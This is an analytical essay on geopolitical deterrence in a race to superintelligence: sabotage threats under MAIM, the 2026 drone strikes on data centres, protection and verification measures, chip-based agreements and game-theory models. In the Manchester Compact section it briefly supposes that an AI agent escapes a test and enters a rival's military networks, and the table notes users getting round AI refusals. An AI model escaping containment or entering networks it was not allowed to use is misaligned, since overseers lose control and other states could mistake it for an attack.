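RAND's commentary calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and sabotage is self-defence. Green's reaction would depend on which description its leaders accepted. If they thought they were building a commercial product, they would see sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

Delaney gives two main reasons to expect the United States to back down. The American public cares much more about avoiding a world war than about dominating China, and if China were worried enough to attack American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own. But American hawks might oppose backing down because it would look weak. Washington might also think the threat is a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" and then done little. Delaney thinks a gradual series of attacks would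 be more convincing than verbal warnings.

Physical attacks would be hard to keep limited. According to Delaney, China apparently couldn't show that long-range missiles launched at American data centres weren't nuclear, so the United States would have to decide how to respond without knowing whether they were. China might therefore avoid such attacks altogether, but its escalation ladder would then lack its most severe step.

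Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25%.

On the same figures, there is a 42% chance that China carries out serious sabotage and a 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. Refusing includes continuing the work at better-protected sites as well as going to war. On these estimates, about two in five sabotage campaigns would fail to make the United States stop, which is a high failure rate for a scheme meant to provide stability.

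The total is sensitive to small changes in the three estimates. If each were ten percentage points lower, the total would be 15%, and if each were ten points higher, it would be 39%. Delaney treats the estimates as largely independent, but also says that China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong response. If American leaders were sure that China would attack and that the United States would then give in, they might never openly race, and MAIM would be working even though nobody would see any sabotage.

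### What the data-centre attacks of 2026 showed

In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) describes structural damage, lost power, and water damage from fighting the fires. A further disruption in April took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline. In September, the company said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the Emirates.

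Ukraine attacked Russian data centres in October. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that drones hit three of the six sites run by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and forced two to close completely. One of these reportedly housed two of the company's three AI supercomputers. RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* says repairs will reportedly take months.

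These attacks confirm part of the case for MAIM. Data centres are easy to find, drones can reach them, and owners can't quickly restore them. Amazon's damaged sites had been out of action for longer than the six months that Delaney uses as his test. Replacing Yandex's supercomputers may take even longer because, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, they run on American-designed Nvidia chips that Russia can't easily obtain.

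Closing a data centre for six months may delay an AI programme by less than six months, because work can move elsewhere. Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf had moved to other regions before the company declared the data lost. Yandex also moved work to its other sites after the first strike, though with limited room for new customers, according to Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations expects the Yandex attacks to have minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia may be three to five years behind the leaders. Nobody has yet tested what such attacks would do to a leading AI project with spare capacity elsewhere.

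The attacks also provide little evidence about deterrence. Iran was retaliating for a war that had already begun, and Ukraine for Russian strikes on its data centres. Neither was trying to stop a bid for AI dominance. The threat of retaliation in kind evidently didn't stop Ukraine and Russia from hitting each other's data centres. Russia's nuclear weapons didn't deter Ukraine from attacking Yandex either, but Ukraine had been fighting for its survival for more than four years. China would be taking a much greater risk if it attacked a data centre on American soil in peacetime.

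Confining the damage to an AI project was also difficult. The strikes on Yandex disrupted email, payments and navigation across Russia, partly because two of the sites handled both AI and everyday services. If Purple attacked a similar site, Green's leaders would face an angry public as well as a damaged AI programme, and would find it harder to back down.

### How scarcity helps the scheme and makes it unequal

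MAIM depends on scarcity. If a data centre takes 24 months to rebuild, Purple can keep it closed for two years with one attack. If automated factories could rebuild it in two months, Purple would need twelve attacks to keep it closed that long. The industrial expansion that would end the intermediate scenario would therefore also make sabotage much less useful.

Money is only part of the delay. Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, so a $10 billion site would equal about 17 days of its budget. But getting the chips, power equipment and builders for a new site would take longer, especially if Purple was also interfering with the chip supply.

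A poorer state would struggle with both the rebuilding and the protection. Suppose Green and Purple, with outputs of 100 and 60, each spend 3 a year on AI, and dispersing and strengthening their data centres would cost each another 1.5. Green would then spend 4.5% of its output and Purple 7.5%. If only Green paid for protection, it could sabotage Purple's AI with little fear that Purple would do the same. Purple would have to stop threatening Green's AI or rely on missiles, which is the unstable outcome that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe.

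If a state with hardly any AI of its own attacks Green's projects, Green has little to sabotage in return. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack a rival's AI, since Russia can't otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models. MAIM therefore applies much better to two rivals of similar strength than to an unequal world, where a decisive advantage is most likely.

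The attacks of 2026 have also made one of Hendrycks and Khoja's warning signs harder to interpret. They would treat heavy protection of AI projects, combined with a refusal to negotiate or allow inspections, as confirmation of hostile intentions. But the Emirates are now considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, and the obvious reason is Iranian drones. If Green moved its data centres underground after seeing Amazon and Yandex lose theirs, Purple couldn't tell whether Green was preparing to dominate the world or just protecting an expensive investment.

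A government has to choose between these aims because the policies that serve them conflict. Delaney notes that a government that wants MAIM to work should put data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and don't feel driven to physical attack. But weaker security would also let criminals and other states steal the models. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour making the AI industry more resilient, so that a rival has less to gain from attacking it.

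## Choosing restraint, protection and agreed limits

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller groups the ways Green could discourage Purple from attacking its AI into three: protecting the AI so that an attack is less likely to work, threatening Purple with greater harm if it attacks, and reassuring Purple by making peace more attractive. A sensible government would combine all three, but some of the measures undermine each other.

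### Protecting AI projects

Mueller lists four kinds of protection: intercepting attacks, hiding the targets, strengthening them, and spreading the work so that no single loss stops it. Green pays for these in advance, even if Purple never planned to attack, and they also slow its progress. If duplicate sites and stricter security slowed Green's AI research by 10%, a nine-month lead would shrink by about 2.4 months over two years. Private companies run most American AI, and Mueller thinks they are well placed to resist such delays unless the government convinces them that the protection is necessary.

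Partial protection may achieve little, because Purple can attack whatever Green has left exposed. Protection also discourages attacks only if attacking is expensive. Suppose that delaying Green's AI is worth $1 billion to Purple, leaving retaliation aside. If a missile campaign costs $100 million, Purple needs better than a 10% chance of success. If a cyberattack costs $1 million, a 0.1% chance is enough, so Purple will still try even if Green cuts the chance from 10% to 1%. Green therefore also needs to recover quickly from cheap attacks that succeed.

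In nuclear strategy, a force "rides out" an attack if it survives and can still respond. Frelinger and Mueller borrow the idea for their AGI Rideout strategy, which calls for the United States to make its AI industry resilient and develop counters to rivals' fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not a plan to win or slow the AGI race. They argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster first and keep its long-term options open, whatever course the race takes.

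Rideout may be even more useful to the state that is behind. In the bargaining model, Purple could tolerate a one-year Green monopoly if it expected Green not to attack during that year. Forces and networks that could survive the year would give it reason to expect that. But Purple has to field its counters in time, which would be hard if Green were 24 months ahead. Either state should worry if its test teams keep finding a single site or supplier whose loss would stop the work, or if new counters keep arriving after the weapons they are meant to stop.

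### Making conventional forces survive too

Purple can protect its nuclear forces with decoys, dispersal and launch orders that don't depend on one network. In the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon would apply similar principles to conventional missiles, using submarines, mobile launchers and bombers.

Suppose Green needs 60 anti-ship missiles to stop a Purple landing on Orange, and keeps 200 at a few known bases. A surprise attack that destroyed 80% of them would leave only 40, and Purple could land. If mobile launchers cut the losses to 50%, 100 would remain, enough to stop the landing. Purple would then gain much less by striking first, and Green would not have to choose between abandoning Orange and threatening nuclear war.

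The extra vehicles, crews and radio links take money from everything else Green wants to buy, and better sensors or a cyberattack could still defeat the scheme. Fearon recommends redundant communications and secure control systems even with today's technology. He also suggests that cyber weapons could slightly favour peace if both sides had roughly equal capabilities, because neither could be sure its own complex operations would work. It would be a bad sign if the opposing team in exercises found more of the launchers each year. For nuclear forces, a move to launch on warning would suggest that a government no longer trusted its weapons to survive an attack.

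### Punishing an attack

MAIM, proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), threatens states that bid for AI dominance, whereas Mueller's second approach threatens states that attack someone else's AI. Green already has much of the military power that Mueller's approach requires, so it may look cheaper than protecting every data centre. The main risk is that carrying out the threat could start the war it was meant to prevent.

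Mueller doubts that retaliation in kind would be enough, since a state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its weaker AI to destroy its rival's. Green would have to threaten something worse. Suppose sabotage is worth 4 to Purple and Green threatens to inflict a loss of 10. Purple should hold back only if it sees more than a 40% chance of suffering that loss. If Green has a 60% chance of identifying the attacker and a 60% chance of then retaliating, the combined chance is 36%, and the threat fails. Raising the chance of identification to 70% raises the combined chance to 42%, which is just enough.

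Better ways of tracing attacks are therefore unusually valuable, and they don't make Purple less safe. Explicit red lines can make Green's threat more believable, but Purple also learns from them how far it can go. The threat is failing if data centres suffer a run of faults that nobody can trace, or if Purple crosses a stated line and Green does nothing.

### Reassuring a rival

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also watch Chinese AI closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society better able to withstand AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Mazarr considers this resilience the most important part of the strategy. He argues that nuclear peace in the Cold War depended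 on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, and that MAIM does the opposite by making the threat of a first strike permanent.

Promises are easy to make, and Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for them to work alone. He relies mainly on a forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment offers total dominance. If he is right, the intermediate scenario may arrive only in a mild form. But if Green gained a 24-month lead, two parts of his strategy would conflict for Purple. Purple could not keep pace, and its leaders would see from their better intelligence exactly how far behind they were. The warning sign would be a measured gap that widened year after year.

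Reassurance also takes time. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals believe actions over words. He thinks rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well. For example, Green could supply Purple with advanced chips every three months and stop if Purple attacked. But those chips would strengthen Purple. Leaving data centres exposed to reassure a rival would conflict with protecting them, as it does under MAIM.

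Mueller suggests that the government avoid exaggerating what AGI could do in war, which would cost it almost nothing. But AI companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate, because it attracts investors.

### Whether the leader can bind itself

If Green is about to gain a decisive advantage, Purple has to trust Green to show restraint once nobody can punish it. *Demonstrating Restraint* analyses this with a small game. Green is either restrained or aggressive, and Purple can't tell which. Purple can attack early, which hurts both sides, or wait. If it waits, Green gains the advantage and chooses whether to use it to destroy Purple's independence. An aggressive Green would gain *V* from doing so but lose *m* for breaking its promise not to, so it keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*.

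If dominance is worth 60 to Green and it loses 20 by breaking a promise, an aggressive Green will promise restraint, wait, and then break its word. Spending money in advance to show good faith doesn't help, because Green loses that money whatever it does later. An aggressive Green also gains more by waiting than a restrained one does, so it has more reason to buy Purple's patience.

*m* is hard to raise because Green's lead would weaken the states that might punish Green, and rapid growth would make any sum Green had pledged look small. Green's leaders could also be replaced, or become more ambitious once dominance was within reach. The table adapts some of the measures the paper considers.

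| Measure | What it costs Green | How it could fail | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public promise, with a law requiring the legislature to approve any first strike | Speed and secrecy | Voters may not care about a broken promise to an enemy | Leaders rely more on covert action or argue that attacks don't count as hostilities |
| AI systems that refuse to help violate another state's sovereignty | Some military and scientific uses | Users get round the refusals, or the next model lacks them | The government keeps some models outside the rule |
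| Chips in a third country, which seizes or destroys them if Green attacks | Dependence on the host | Green takes them back by force or no longer needs them | Green builds enough capacity at home to do without them |
| Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack | Freedom to strike first | Either side tricks the sensors, or Green uses other weapons | Green keeps building weapons without the restriction |
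| Automatic shutdown of important military systems after a first strike | The risk of disarming itself by mistake | An enemy fakes the trigger | Tests produce false alarms |

Lawmakers would have to word the legal measure carefully. An American bill from 2014 defined a significant armed conflict partly as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An hour-long attack by autonomous weapons might not qualify.

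We can roughly estimate how much the third measure would put at risk. Suppose Green could use its dominance to take a tenth of Purple's annual output of 60. That is 6 a year, or 60 in total by the earlier model's valuation. If Green spends 3 a year on AI, all of it on chips that last four years, its entire stock cost 12. Placing every chip abroad would therefore put at risk only a fifth of what Green stood to gain. Scarcity raises that share somewhat, because chips that Green can't replace for two years are worth more to it than their price.

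So the measures don't solve the commitment problem when Purple is sure that Green will gain a decisive advantage and that Green wants to exploit it. *Demonstrating Restraint* finds that credible promises are difficult in that case, though perhaps possible with major policy efforts and technical breakthroughs. Its argument is much stronger when Purple has doubts. In an earlier example, reducing Purple's estimate of the chance that Green would exploit its lead from 50% to 40% was enough to keep the peace. Green also needs to keep its promise only until Purple catches up, which may be a matter of months.

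### Why ordinary arms control fits AI badly

Green and Purple could try to avoid the problem by agreeing to limit their AI. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so inspectors would need access to the systems themselves. AI is so widespread in the economy and the armed forces that this access would reveal far more than treaty compliance. States could tolerate nuclear inspections because a visit to a power station revealed little about their conventional forces.

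Vaynman and Volpe instead propose making military uses of AI easy to recognise. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would give military AI digital marks or distinctive hardware and run it on separate networks. Members would supply advanced military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. They cite the history of rockets. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had put missiles in hardened silos to protect them and left space launchers above ground, so the two became easy to tell apart.

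Companies would have to spend money to comply with an agreement, but they might lose more by staying out of it. For example, the American chemical industry could have lost $600 million a year if it had been excluded from the markets regulated by the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The cartel's weakness is that a state could leave the marks off a secret drone force. Vaynman and Volpe say in a footnote that their scheme works only if any secret advantage is small and short-lived and the first state to reach AGI cannot eliminate its rivals. A 24-month lead would probably break both conditions. The cartel therefore suits a world in which leads last a few months, and states would have to create it before any state gained a large lead. Unmarked AI weapons on a battlefield would show that members were cheating.

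### Counting chips while they are scarce

Vaynman and Volpe also doubt that AI has useful choke points, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek built competitive models despite American limits on chip sales. But counting a rival's chips is easier than denying it any. In *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a secure processor to each advanced AI chip. The processor could provide proof of what the chip had been doing or block forbidden work, and would disable the chip if someone tampered with it. Two rival blocs could each supply one of two processors, so that the chip worked only when both agreed. The extra hardware might add 5–10% to costs.

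Chips like these could support two kinds of promise. The first preserves the balance of power, for example by capping the computing power each state uses to train a model. The second protects sovereignty by barring states from developing anything that would defeat another state's nuclear deterrent. A leading state would prefer the second because it could keep most of its lead. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a lagging state that accepted the second might be too far behind to catch up by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared. Purple should therefore press for the first while it still has bargaining power.

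The chips could also enforce rules that no state could change alone. Of these proposals, this comes closest to solving the commitment problem, because Green would accept the rules while it and Purple were still roughly equal and could not repeal them alone after pulling ahead. Green could still cheat if it secretly found a flaw that let it escape the rules, and it might then refuse to approve the update that would fix the flaw. Some military uses would also be hard to identify, since a chip may be unable to detect whether it is steering a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs.

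Scarcity makes checking easier because only a few factories make the best chips. If their records show that Green received 1,050,000 chips and Green declares 1,000,000, inspectors know that 50,000 are missing from the declaration. Inspectors could also test a random 1 in 1,000 of the declared chips for tampering. This would have a 63% chance of catching at least one altered chip if 1,000 had been altered, but only about a 10% chance if 100 had. A single altered chip might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system.

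This advantage may not last. According to Aarne and Petrie, no state yet has the full supply chain for the most advanced chips at home, but a state that built one could gradually leave the agreement by making chips without the secure processor. Better algorithms would also make each hidden chip more useful. If the computing power needed for a given task halved every year, the 50,000 missing chips could do as much after four years as 800,000 can now. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an estimate that the secure hardware could take "several years" to develop, so it might be ready just as chip counts became less informative. New chip factories that no inspector had visited would be the clearest warning that a state was leaving the agreement.

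### Keeping people in control of nuclear launch

The agreement between China and the United States that humans must control nuclear weapons is much narrower. Under it, a state that fears attack cannot threaten to retaliate automatically, and compliance is hard to check. States already put electronic locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised firing, but *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that these locks restrain individuals, not the military as a whole.

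A more precise rule could state how many people must approve a launch and the minimum time they must be given to decide. If commanders in exercises had less and less time to question a machine's advice, that would suggest human control was becoming a formality.

On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so an agreement could include most of the major nuclear powers.

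Green could sign a general statement without giving up much, so signing would tell Purple little about Green's intentions. Disclosing incidents could be more useful. If one of Green's AI agents escaped from a test and entered Purple's military networks, an immediate report might stop Purple from treating the intrusion as the start of an attack. If governments signed the compact but stayed silent about incidents that later became public, Purple would have no reason to rely on it.

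### When racing gives way to cooperation

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but sabotage is the better choice for each whatever its rival does, so both choose it. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes growing risks to both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

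The illustrative payoffs below, which are not Root's own, show how the change can happen. In each cell, Green's payoff comes first. The second column of payoffs assumes that a state that sabotages alone gains a wonder weapon worth 3, which lowers its victim's payoff by 6. The third assumes that each state that chooses sabotage also races carelessly, adding a 25% chance of a disaster that would lower both states' payoffs by 20, or 5 on average.

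| Choices | Economic gains only | With wonder weapons | With weapons and shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only Green sabotages | 4, 0 | 7, −6 | 2, −11 |
| Only Purple sabotages | 0, 4 | −6, 7 | −11, 2 |
| Both sabotage | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −9, −9 |

In the first two games, Green does better by choosing sabotage, whatever Purple does. In the third, Green does better by matching Purple's choice. If Purple cooperates, Green gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by choosing sabotage. If Purple chooses sabotage, Green gets −11 by cooperating and −9 by choosing sabotage. Green should therefore cooperate only if it is more than two-thirds sure that Purple will too. Inspections and chip records could provide that confidence.

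With wonder weapons, sabotage is always the better choice if each careless racer adds less than a 20% chance of disaster, and cooperation is always better above 35%. Trust affects the choice only between those two levels. Without wonder weapons, cooperation becomes the better choice at 5%. The prospect of a large military lead therefore makes agreement much harder, which is a reason to negotiate before either side expects such a lead.

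Even then, the agreement might be narrow. The cooperation that emerges in Root's final game supports nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI from spreading. Green and Purple could cooperate to keep such systems from terrorists while still competing for the military lead.
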